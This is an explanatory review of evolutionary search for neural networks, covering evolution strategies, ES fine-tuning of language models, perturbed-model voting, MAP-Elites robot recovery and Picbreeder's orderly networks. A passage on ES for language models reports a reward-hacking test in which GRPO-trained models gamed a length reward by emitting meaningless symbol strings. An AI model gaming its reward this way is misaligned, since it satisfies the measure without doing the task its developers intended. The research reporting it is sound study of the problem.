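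A population can also survive frequent mutations by making use of the mutants. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2014), in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated RNA-like molecules that copy one another, at a mutation rate that altered more than half of all copies. The population that survived was on a steep peak, and most mutants of its main sequence could not reproduce. But some of these mutants could still copy other molecules, and the population depended on them to do so. It quickly outcompeted molecules that relied on tolerating mutations. Perturbed copies of a neural network don't usually interact like this, so the digital organisms are a closer analogy.

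### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of search methods that apply the same idea to numbers such as a network's weights. In the version that researchers now use on large networks, a program starts with weights w and makes N copies of the network. It adds random noise to every weight in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so copy n has weights w + σ·ε_n. It runs every copy on the task and rescales the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If z_n is the rescaled score of copy n, the program then updates the original weights:

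w ← w + α · (1/N) · Σ z_n · ε_n

Here α sets the size of the step. The update moves the weights towards copies that scored above average and away from the others. Suppose the network has one weight, and two copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1 score 7 and 5. Their rescaled scores are +1 and −1, so the sum divided by two is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the weight rises by α. The program then discards the copies and makes new ones around the updated weights. The next generation therefore starts from a blend of all the copies, not from the single best copy. The program never calculates a gradient.

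Because the program scores the copies and not the original, it improves the average score of a cloud of networks. To see what this changes, write f for the score and expand it around w:

f(w + σε) ≈ f(w) + σ · ε·∇f(w) + (σ²/2) · εᵀHε

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of f changes from place to place. Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears, because each component of ε is positive as often as negative. In the last term, the product of two different components also averages to zero, but the square of each component averages to one. That leaves only the diagonal entries of H, whose sum is its trace:

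average score ≈ f(w) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

At a peak the diagonal entries are zero or negative, so the second term is a penalty. It is larger for sharper peaks and grows with the square of the noise.

Suppose the score of a one-weight network has two peaks far apart. The score is 10 − 5x² near one and 8 − x² near the other, where x is the distance from the peak. The second derivatives are −10 and −2, so copies scattered around each peak with standard deviation σ have average scores of 10 − 5σ² and 8 − σ². These averages are equal when 4σ² = 2, or σ ≈ 0.71.

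| Noise σ | Average on the narrow peak | Average on the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 7.99 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 7.75 |
| 0.71 | 7.48 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 7.00 |

Above 0.71, the cloud of perturbed copies does better on the lower but broader peak, just as genomes do at a high mutation rate. Whether ES reaches that peak depends on where it starts, since it moves step by step like gradient descent. Gradient noise may also lead training towards flat regions, but ES favours them because of the objective it maximises.

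### Tolerance to changed weights

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) first tested ES on landscapes with only two variables. One was a hill with a hole at the top where the score was zero. With σ = 0.16, ES centred its perturbed copies on the hole, because most of them landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as an ordinary gradient method did. On another landscape, the path to higher scores became steadily narrower, and ES with a large σ could not follow it to the end, so robustness to changed weights can come with lower performance.

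They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES with σ = 0.02, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method called TRPO, and a genetic algorithm that repeatedly copied the best 5% of a population with small random changes. From each method they took ten networks that scored about 6,000. They made 1,000 perturbed copies of each, again with σ = 0.02, and compared the copies' median score with the original's. The ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others.

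The genetic algorithm's networks were the least robust, even when Lehman and colleagues perturbed them only as much as the mutations used to evolve them (σ = 0.00224). Larger mutations had destabilised the genetic algorithm because too few of the copies still performed well. So mutation and selection don't automatically produce networks that tolerate changed weights. The method that produced them in this experiment maximised the average score of widely scattered copies of a network.

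This test also favours ES, because it perturbed the networks' weights in the same way that training had at every step. Lehman and colleagues left open whether networks that tolerate changed weights also cope better with a noisy environment or new opponents.

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, questioned whether the cloud is important. Finite differences is a standard way of estimating a slope by comparing a function's value at one point with its values nearby. Some versions perturb all the weights at random, as ES does, but divide each measured change by the squared length of the perturbation. With n weights, the perturbation's length is close to σ√n and varies little. For the walking networks it would be about 8.17, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Dividing by a nearly constant number changes the size of the step but not its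 direction, so with many weights and enough copies the two methods do almost the same thing.

This proof doesn't show that ES follows the ordinary gradient. Raisbeck and colleagues note that it does so only if σ is small. The traditional method that Lehman and colleagues had in mind uses tiny perturbations. The method in the proof uses perturbations as large as those of ES, so it should also favour broad peaks. Raisbeck and colleagues nevertheless suspect that ES succeeds because σ is small in practice. The walking experiment is some evidence against this, since the ES networks were more robust than those trained by TRPO, a gradient method. But TRPO also differs from ES in other ways, such as exploring with random actions instead of random weights.

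### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

An even simpler form of evolution amounts to gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a program that adds a little random noise to all the weights of one network, keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise restores the old weights.

Suppose there is one weight and the loss rises to the right. The program rejects every change to the right, so half of its attempts leave the weight where it was. It accepts every change to the left. Averaged over all attempts, the weight moves by −σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ to the left. With many weights, the same thing happens along the direction of the gradient, while accepted changes at right angles to it average out. In the limit of small mutations, the weights therefore follow

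dw/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) · ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖ + random noise

A program that randomly mutates a model's weights and keeps only the mutations that don't raise the loss performs gradient descent with steps of fixed length, plus noise. If the program also accepts some harmful mutations, with probability e^(−β·ΔL) for a rise of ΔL in the loss, its average movement becomes ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutations. Whitelam and colleagues checked the theory on networks with 90 and 7,489 weights. Single runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of many runs followed it closely.

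The result holds only when mutations are small and the loss is a fixed function of the weights. The proof also covers only a single network, so it doesn't apply to populations that exchange information or to methods that change a network's architecture. Each run corresponds to gradient descent with noise, which disappears only in the average over runs.

Mutation and selection don't necessarily find solutions that gradient descent would miss. The penalty that evolution strategies (ES) place on sharp peaks also shrinks with σ², the variance of the perturbations, and becomes negligible when σ is small. ES should favor networks that tolerate changed weights only if the perturbations are large enough to lower the scores of networks on sharp peaks.

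### Evolution strategies for language models

For years, ES seemed impractical for language models because they have billions of weights to perturb. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies per step for networks with a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used only 30 copies per step to fine-tune models with up to eight billion weights. To save memory, the program stores the random seed of each perturbation and regenerates the noise when needed.

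The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, a correct answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The test compared ES with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, which lost plasticity in the ant robot, and GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. All methods evaluated the same number of training examples. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven models, with the better of two GRPO versions.

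| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used a single group of settings for ES.

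They also tested for reward hacking by rewarding a model with seven billion weights for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were right. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced a model that wrote short strings of meaningless symbols. ES used no KL penalty, yet its models earned similar rewards without this behaviour. Rewards also varied less with ES, with a standard deviation over four runs of 0.004 or 0.008, depending on the settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

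Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution is usually surrounded by poor ones. In the two-peak example, such a solution would be a narrow peak that a cloud avoids. They point out that reinforcement learning picks each token at random, which gives a model many chances to find a trick by accident, whereas each perturbed copy always writes its most likely token. They say their account still lacks direct evidence.

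If their explanation is right, ES would still learn a trick that works for almost every perturbed copy, because such a trick is a broad peak in the reward. The habits that whole ensembles of reward models favoured, such as writing lists or longer answers, may well be tricks of this kind. Qiu and colleagues also expect ES models to resist adversarial attacks better, but the experiments described here measured only rewards, accuracy and how far the models moved from their starting point.

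### Coverage of solutions

A model that is useful for research need not be right on its first attempt if someone can check many attempts. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared ES and reinforcement learning by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

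where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20%, but pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A problem for which no sampled answer is right contributes nothing, however large k is.

On school maths problems, reinforcement learning tended to do better when the model had one attempt, but ES did better from about two attempts. With many attempts, some models did better before reinforcement learning than after it. On three harder maths tests, Hayes and colleagues counted the problems that a seven-billion-weight model gained or lost the ability to solve during fine-tuning. It gained 84 and lost 24 with ES, but gained 52 and lost 106 with reinforcement learning. For more than a quarter of the problems it lost with reinforcement learning, it gave almost the same wrong answer every time. ES also did better when the researchers used the most common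 of many answers.

For these harder tests, Hayes and colleagues used reinforcement-learning models that other groups had released, so differences in training recipes may explain part of the gap. Their experiments covered models with up to 32 billion weights.

The diversity in these results is among the outputs of a single trained network. ES uses a population of networks during training but then discards it, so only one network has to run afterwards.

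### Keeping the best of thousands of guesses

RandOpt, the method in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), makes up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of a pretrained model and tests them on a small set of examples. It keeps the best copies, usually 50, and answers new questions by a vote among them. Since there is only one generation, improvements can't build up over repeated steps as they do in evolution.

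Drawing all of a language model's weights at random would be a hopeless way to find a good model, but Gan and Isola found that guessing works near pretrained weights if the model is large enough. Across Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the probability that a random perturbation with σ = 0.001 improved the score on a task by a given margin rose steadily with model size. They call the surroundings of a large model a thicket because they contain so many improved versions.

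They also found that the improved versions were specialists. They ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including maths, programming and chemistry, and calculated

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on two tasks

The discordance is close to 0 when the same copies do best on every task and 1 when the rankings are unrelated. Discordance rose with model size. This may explain how pretrained weights can lie in a flat region of the pretraining loss and still have many better versions nearby. A perturbation that helps with maths and harms chemistry may leave the average loss over all the pretraining text almost unchanged.

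The variety among perturbed copies seems to come from pretraining. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves. Perturbed copies of a network trained on several kinds of curve continued a line in many different ways. Copies of a network trained only on straight lines barely differed, and perturbing an untrained network had almost no effect.

With 50 votes, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation. But in the main comparison, PPO and GRPO models gave only one answer to each question. When all three older methods voted over 50 answers on Countdown, they reached about 79% with a model of seven billion weights. RandOpt reached 70% with 2,000 perturbations, although it took only 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors. Much of RandOpt's improvement was also superficial. On school maths problems, one model gained 19.0 percentage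 points by putting answers in the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems it had got wrong before.

### Perturbing only the outputs

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. On Countdown, perturbing only one component of the network's first layer kept at least 85% of the improvement.

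Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged. At each step, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. They gave each member its own fixed list of random numbers to add to the logits at every step and for every question. Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 50% and "then" 40%. If a member adds 0.3 to the logit of "then", its relative probability rises to 0.4 × e^0.3, or 0.54, which is more than the 0.5 for "so", and the member writes "then" instead. One changed word can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer. As in RandOpt, the best 50 members vote.

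The table compares the methods on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights. "Averaged weights" is a model soup made from 50 selected copies. "Ordinary sampling" is a vote among 50 answers that the unchanged model generated with its usual randomness.

| Task | Unchanged model | Averaged weights | Perturbed weights, vote | Perturbed outputs, vote | Ordinary sampling, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
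| Countdown | 66.6% | 68.4% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 62.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 36.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3% | 66.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Stories (ROCStories) | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Chemical reactions (USPTO) | 28.6% | 31.9% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

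Perturbing the outputs did at least as well as perturbing the weights on five of the seven tasks, even though the members were selected from 1,000 candidates instead of 5,000. In a separate comparison with 5,000 members for both methods, 22 of 28 combinations of model and task showed no statistically significant difference. Perturbing the outputs did better in three of the other six, and perturbing the weights did better in three, none of which involved reasoning tasks. The chemistry scores are less impressive than they look, because the members with perturbed outputs often just answered with the most common type of reaction.

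Averaging the selected copies' weights achieved little, because random perturbations mostly cancel. The average of 50 independent perturbations is about a seventh as large as each of them, so the averaged model is almost the same as the original. RandOpt's gains depend on combining the copies' answers.

Dufour and colleagues also explain why weights and outputs are nearly interchangeable here. A small change to the weights shifts each logit by an amount roughly proportional to the change. At σ = 0.001, this linear approximation reproduced about 90% of the cases in which a perturbed network chose a different token. At σ = 0.006 it reproduced only 25%, so larger perturbations have effects that it misses.

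Ordinary sampling did nearly as well as either method on most tasks, but selection was more useful for weaker models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 37.4% with perturbed and selected weights, compared with at most 34.3% with ordinary sampling. A fixed perturbation can be tested on some questions and reused on others, whereas sampling draws new random numbers for every token and so has no lasting members to choose between.

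For images, Dufour and colleagues tested robustness to distribution shift, including on the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. They started from a pretrained network with 6.7 billion weights. Perturbing its weights raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by 0.3 points, while perturbing its outputs raised it by 5.0 points. But a single calculated adjustment to the class scores, without randomness or voting, also raised it by 5.0 points. The gain from perturbing the outputs therefore came from a better threshold between the two classes, and diversity contributed little.

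### Different weights and different answers

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers another reason why random changes can help pretrained models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić trained a single list of numbers for each layer and added it to the layer's activations, using the same list for every input. Averaged over 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many trainable parameters. If a constant shift is enough to bring out abilities that a model already has, some random perturbations will shift the activations in a useful direction by luck. The perturbed copies would then share the same abilities and be specialists only in how they apply them.

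Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in the weights, and their language experiments only went up to seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the densest thickets around larger models. On the tasks the two papers share, however, a successful vote among perturbed networks is not evidence that the networks work differently inside, because a vote can only use differences in answers, and different weights are one of several ways to produce those. Deep ensembles get different answers from separate training runs, which take much more computation.

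Perturbing the weights produces varied outputs with little compute, but all 50 members are copies of the same network, so they start with the same mistakes. The perturbations might avoid some of these mistakes, because their effect varies from question to question, but accuracy after voting doesn't measure how often this happens. A developer who wants protection against correlated failure would have to compare the members' errors directly.

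A network's tolerance to changes in its weights depends on which weights training produces. Each walking network trained with ES had this tolerance without any vote, and adding random numbers to a network's outputs would not provide it.

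## Keeping an archive of diverse solutions

Evolution strategies discard their population and finish with one network. Other evolutionary searches keep many different solutions, including some that score well below the best. One search gives a robot thousands of ways to walk, so that if it is damaged, it can look for one that still works. Another, a website where people breed pictures, produced networks whose internal structure is unusually orderly.

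### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) worked with a six-legged robot whose gait depends on 36 settings that determine how far and when each leg's joints move. Each setting can take 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits, far too many for a damaged robot to search by trial and error.

Cully and colleagues therefore did most of the searching in advance, in a simulator, with a method they called MAP-Elites. An engineer first chooses the features of behaviour in which solutions should differ. For this robot, the features were the fractions of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground. Rounding each fraction to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 divides all possible gaits into 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The program then does the following:

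1. It simulates 400 random gaits and stores the fastest one in each cell.
2. It copies a stored gait, chosen at random regardless of speed.
3. It gives each of the copy's 36 settings a 5% chance of changing to a random value, so about two settings change.
4. It simulates the copy for five seconds, measuring how far the robot walks and how long each leg touches the ground.
5. It stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait, and otherwise discards it.

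The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has simulated 40 million gaits. Each gait competes only with others of its own type. Suppose the fastest gait moves at 0.4 metres per second, and the fastest one that barely uses the left middle leg moves at 0.2. A search for speed alone would soon drop the slower gait, but MAP-Elites keeps it, and it may be the best choice if that leg breaks.

A finished archive held about 13,000 gaits. Building one took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but each robot design needs only one archive. MAP-Elites makes new gaits by changing stored ones, which was much more productive than generating gaits at random. After 20 million simulations, its stored gaits averaged 0.22 metres per second. An archive filled with the best of 20 million random gaits had a third fewer entries, which averaged 0.06 metres per second. Small changes to a good gait of one type often produce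 a good gait of another type, so progress in one cell helps to fill others.

### How the damaged robot chooses a gait

The archive contains a predicted speed for every gait, but the predictions come from a simulation of an undamaged robot. When the real robot slows down, a program starts testing gaits and correcting the predictions. It doesn't try to find out what is broken. After a test of gait a, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for any gait b is

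new prediction(b) = old prediction(b) + k(a, b) · [measured speed(a) − old prediction(a)]

Here k measures how similar the two gaits are. It is 1 if each of the six legs spends the same fraction of time on the ground in both gaits, and it approaches 0 as the gaits become more different. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, if only one leg's fraction differs, k is about 0.75 for a difference of 0.25 and about 0.06 for a difference of 1.

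One failed test can rule out a whole family of similar gaits. Suppose the program tests a gait with a predicted speed of 0.40 metres per second and the robot reaches only 0.10, an error of −0.30. The predicted speed of a very similar gait (k = 0.75) then drops from 0.38 to about 0.15. The prediction for a very different gait (k = 0.06) drops only from 0.30 to 0.28, so that gait now looks better.

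The program also tracks the uncertainty of each prediction and gives a small bonus to gaits whose predictions are less certain. It stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed the program still predicts for any gait, or after 20 tests.

Cully and colleagues tried the robot in six conditions. In each, they ran five recoveries with each of eight separately built archives. The table compares the median speeds with those of a standard hand-designed gait, in which the robot always stands on at least three legs.

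| Condition | Standard gait | Gait chosen from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight tests. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 tests.

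### Why the archive helps

The standard gait can't adapt, so its performance shows how serious the damage was, but it is a weak baseline. Cully and colleagues made a fairer comparison in simulation, where they removed each leg in turn and compared their full method with versions that left out parts of it.

| Method | Speed after 17 tests | Speed after 150 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
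| Random picks from the archive | 0.21 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Archive searched without its predicted speeds | 0.20 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Same kind of search over all 36 settings, no archive | 0.04 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

Most of the benefit came from the archive. After 17 tests, even random picks from it were about five times as fast as the solutions found by a search without it. The predictions added a smaller but consistent gain.

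An ensemble usually needs most of its members to be right because it combines their outputs, whereas the robot needs only one gait that works. If an injury ruined 90% of the archive, a vote among the gaits would fail, but eight independent random picks would have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of including at least one working gait. Similar gaits tend to fail together, so after one fails, the update rule moves the search away from that family.

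This works because the robot can measure its own speed within seconds and can tolerate a few failures. An image classifier gets no such signal when given an unfamiliar photograph, so it would have no way to choose the right member of an archive. The same problem arises when all the reward models overrate an answer and there is no outside check.

The archive must also contain a movement that still works after the damage. Cully and colleagues tested a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin under 14 kinds of damage. The arm reached the bin in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, because the movements that would have worked were outside the archive. The engineer's choice of features therefore limits what the robot can recover from, although in simulated walking tests even six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave useful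 archives. Archives built on flat ground also helped damaged robots walk on slopes of up to 10 degrees, so they can help with changes in terrain as well as damage.

### Archives of larger networks

A search over 36 settings is small for neural networks. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (Colas, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to networks with about 100,000 weights that control a simulated four-legged robot. It compared four ways of producing new networks for the archive. One was random mutation, as in the original method. The other three used evolution strategies, with 10,000 perturbed copies per step, to improve performance, to make behaviour more novel, or to alternate between the two.

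They then disabled one joint or one whole leg and used Cully and colleagues' procedure to find a replacement network. With archives built by random mutation or by searching for novelty alone, the robot scored about 1,000, the same as it would for standing still. With the other two kinds of archive, it moved forward in all 12 damage conditions.

The useless archives from random mutation filled far more cells than any of the others. They contained many ways of moving, but no good ones. Colas and colleagues conclude that wide coverage is a poor guide to recovery, and that a moderately filled archive of strong solutions is better. Random mutation had been enough for 36 settings, but improving a network with 100,000 weights this way is much harder.

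Diversity still helped in the successful archives. Colas and colleagues also tested each damaged body with the network that had performed best before the damage, and in most cases the network chosen from the archive did significantly better. But keeping the best network in each cell preserved enough variety that deliberately searching for novelty made little difference. Archives built only to improve performance worked about as well as those that alternated between improving performance and searching for novelty.

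Searching for novelty mattered more when improving the score led the wrong way. In a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end, the version that pursued only performance got stuck, while those that searched for novelty at least part of the time reached the goal. In another task, a simulated humanoid had to get around a U-shaped wall. Alternating between performance and novelty worked there, but pursuing either one alone did not.

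### Breeding pictures without a goal

In the robot experiments, the archive remains useful after the search has ended. Picbreeder's archive was instead a public gallery of pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, where visitors to the website found starting points for breeding new pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program mutated or combined the parents' networks to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a result they liked, and others could continue from it. Nobody set an overall goal, and a user breeding a picture of an egg could switch to a teapot if one appeared.

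Each network takes the position of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour of that point. Running the network on every point produces a picture that is a complete record of its behaviour. Nobody could obtain such a record for a language model. The activity of each hidden unit also forms a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up its output.

The networks evolved through an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and occasionally adds units and connections. The units compute various functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve centred on the middle of the picture has the same value at equal distances to the left and right, so a single unit can make everything that depends on it symmetrical.

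### The same picture from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train other networks to draw three Picbreeder pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained networks with the same layered design from new random weights for 100,000 steps. Every step used all the points in the picture, so although they call the method stochastic gradient descent, there was no gradient noise that could explain the results.

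The trained networks drew nearly the same pictures as the evolved ones, but their hidden units looked very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, whereas the trained skull network's layers showed irregular patterns that became symmetrical only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if parts that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite ideal a unified factored representation.

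Suppose two networks draw a picture whose brightness depends only on the horizontal distance x from the centre. One computes a·x² everywhere, while the other uses a₁·x² on the left and a₂·x² on the right. If all three weights equal 1, the pictures are identical, so testing the outputs cannot distinguish the networks. But raising a to 1.2 brightens both sides equally, while raising a₁ brightens only the left, so an improvement that the second network learned from examples on the left would not carry over to the right. If a₁ also affected the background colour, the second network would be entangled as well. Kumar and colleagues worry that large models have these problems and therefore generalise worse where training data are sparse.

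To test the real networks, they varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved skull, changing some single weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, changing one weight swung the stem around. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning.

A network can be sensitive to changes in its weights and still respond to them in an orderly way, so these tests don't measure flatness. Opening the skull's mouth, for example, changes many points and raises the loss, but the picture is still a skull.

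Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained networks might be just as orderly but spread each feature over many units, so that it can't be seen in any single one. They changed random combinations of weights and looked at the main patterns across whole layers. The patterns were slightly more orderly than single units, but the contrast with the evolved networks remained. Networks that used only ReLU units were also fractured.

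### What the comparison leaves open

Kumar and colleagues present the networks evolved in Picbreeder as evidence that more orderly solutions exist. They don't claim that Picbreeder's search is better than gradient descent. The evidence is three small pictures, judged by eye. They selected the weight changes they show to present both kinds of network at their best, and they also published the complete set. They did not measure how either kind of network performs under distribution shift.

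The choice of pictures also favours evolution. Each picture came from a network that people had already bred successfully, so an orderly way to draw it was certain to exist. The results don't show how often evolution would find an orderly way to draw a picture chosen in advance.

The evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Kumar and colleagues see this as clear evidence that the model used separate procedures. But a single procedure for adding could also give these results if the model read the numbers less reliably in some sentences. GPT-4 no longer made the error, but correct answers don't rule out separate procedures, since the trained skull network also had perfect outputs. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies in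 which researchers looked inside language models and found them doing arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each for a limited range of numbers. This is stronger evidence of fracture, although there is no orderly language model to compare them with.

### Making gradient descent produce orderly networks

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions without a population. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved Picbreeder network, randomized its connection weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its hidden units became symmetrical, but the result depended heavily on the training settings.

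They also produced orderly structure without copying evolved wiring. They trained a densely connected network, removed one unit from each pair with nearly the same activity, and trained the rest further. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clearer shapes and more symmetry.

To score such networks, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Removing weights in three standard ways gave scores of zero on all three Picbreeder pictures. Removing similar units left the same number of weights but gave scores above zero, so which connections were kept mattered more than how many. The score also depended on depth, and for each picture it peaked at a particular intermediate number of layers.

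When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures, the same method no longer produced orderly units. Larger models may have the same problem, since they have to learn a vast number of things at once. Kumar and colleagues had hoped that a network that saw many related examples might unify what they have in common. Three unrelated pictures are a poor test of this because they have much less in common than, say, a thousand pictures of skulls.

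Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include two of the researchers behind the Picbreeder comparison, instead changed the training loss. They added a second network that has to compress the first network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The first network minimises

total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. The second network learns only from the activity that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns, and the pressure to remove them would weaken.

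With this penalty, networks trained to draw the butterfly had more symmetrical units, though the results varied with the seed and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. Sheppard and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, on division modulo 97. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With ordinary weight decay, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The most effective version of the penalty cut this to 8,000 steps.

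Part of this improvement may come simply from forcing activity to vary in fewer ways, and have little to do with learning what regular structure looks like. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights also helped, reducing the median to between 33,000 and 41,000 steps. The new problems came from the same small set as the training problems, so the experiment shows faster generalisation but not robustness to distribution shift. The two-layer transformer is also much smaller than the models that Kumar and colleagues are concerned about.

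### Diversity, selection and the order of discovery

Mutation and selection alone don't seem to explain Picbreeder's orderly networks. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people involved. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals, which suggests they were less orderly.

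Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. Among the ancestors of the skull image, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, then a face-like pattern, and later the skull. Later networks inherited the symmetry and built on it. Gradient descent, by contrast, moved directly towards the finished picture and learned the two sides separately.

Diversity would then have helped indirectly, because the gallery preserved pictures that had no obvious use, and some turned out to be good starting points for others. The finished skull network contains no archive and gains nothing from other networks, whereas the robot needs its alternatives when a failure occurs.

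But Picbreeder differed from gradient descent in several ways at once. People chose the parents, and people tend to like symmetry. The networks started small and grew, and the gallery let users change goals. Woolley and Stanley removed people and set a fixed target, which changed most of these conditions together, so their result can't show which one mattered. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which could help separate the role of human taste, but it aims to recreate the conditions of the original search, not the quality of its networks.

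The maze results of Colas and colleagues show that intermediate steps can determine whether a search reaches its goal, but not whether those steps leave a more orderly network. To isolate the effect of the sequence, researchers could train one network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in sequence and another on the skull alone, with the same architecture and number of steps. The methods of Do and colleagues and of Sheppard and colleagues already show that a network can become partly orderly without such a sequence.

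## Crab circuits that differ inside and behave alike

The evolved and trained skull networks produced the same picture in different ways. Biologists have found similar cases in living animals, where they can also test how these hidden differences affect behavior when conditions change. The best-studied example is a group of nerve cells that drives part of a crab's stomach.

### A small circuit with a steady rhythm

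The stomatogastric ganglion of the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, has only 26 neurons. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second and moves the muscles that filter food on its way out of the stomach. Three groups of neurons fire in sequence. The pacemaker group fires a burst of electrical pulses and inhibits the other two. When the burst ends, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron recovers and fires, followed by the pyloric (PY) neurons, and then the pacemaker group fires again.

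Biologists describe the pattern by its phases, the points in the cycle at which each neuron starts and stops firing. If a cycle lasts 1.5 seconds and the LP neuron starts 0.8 seconds after the pacemaker, its starting phase is 0.53. The rhythm can speed up or slow down several times over while its phases stay almost the same, so the muscles still contract in the right order.

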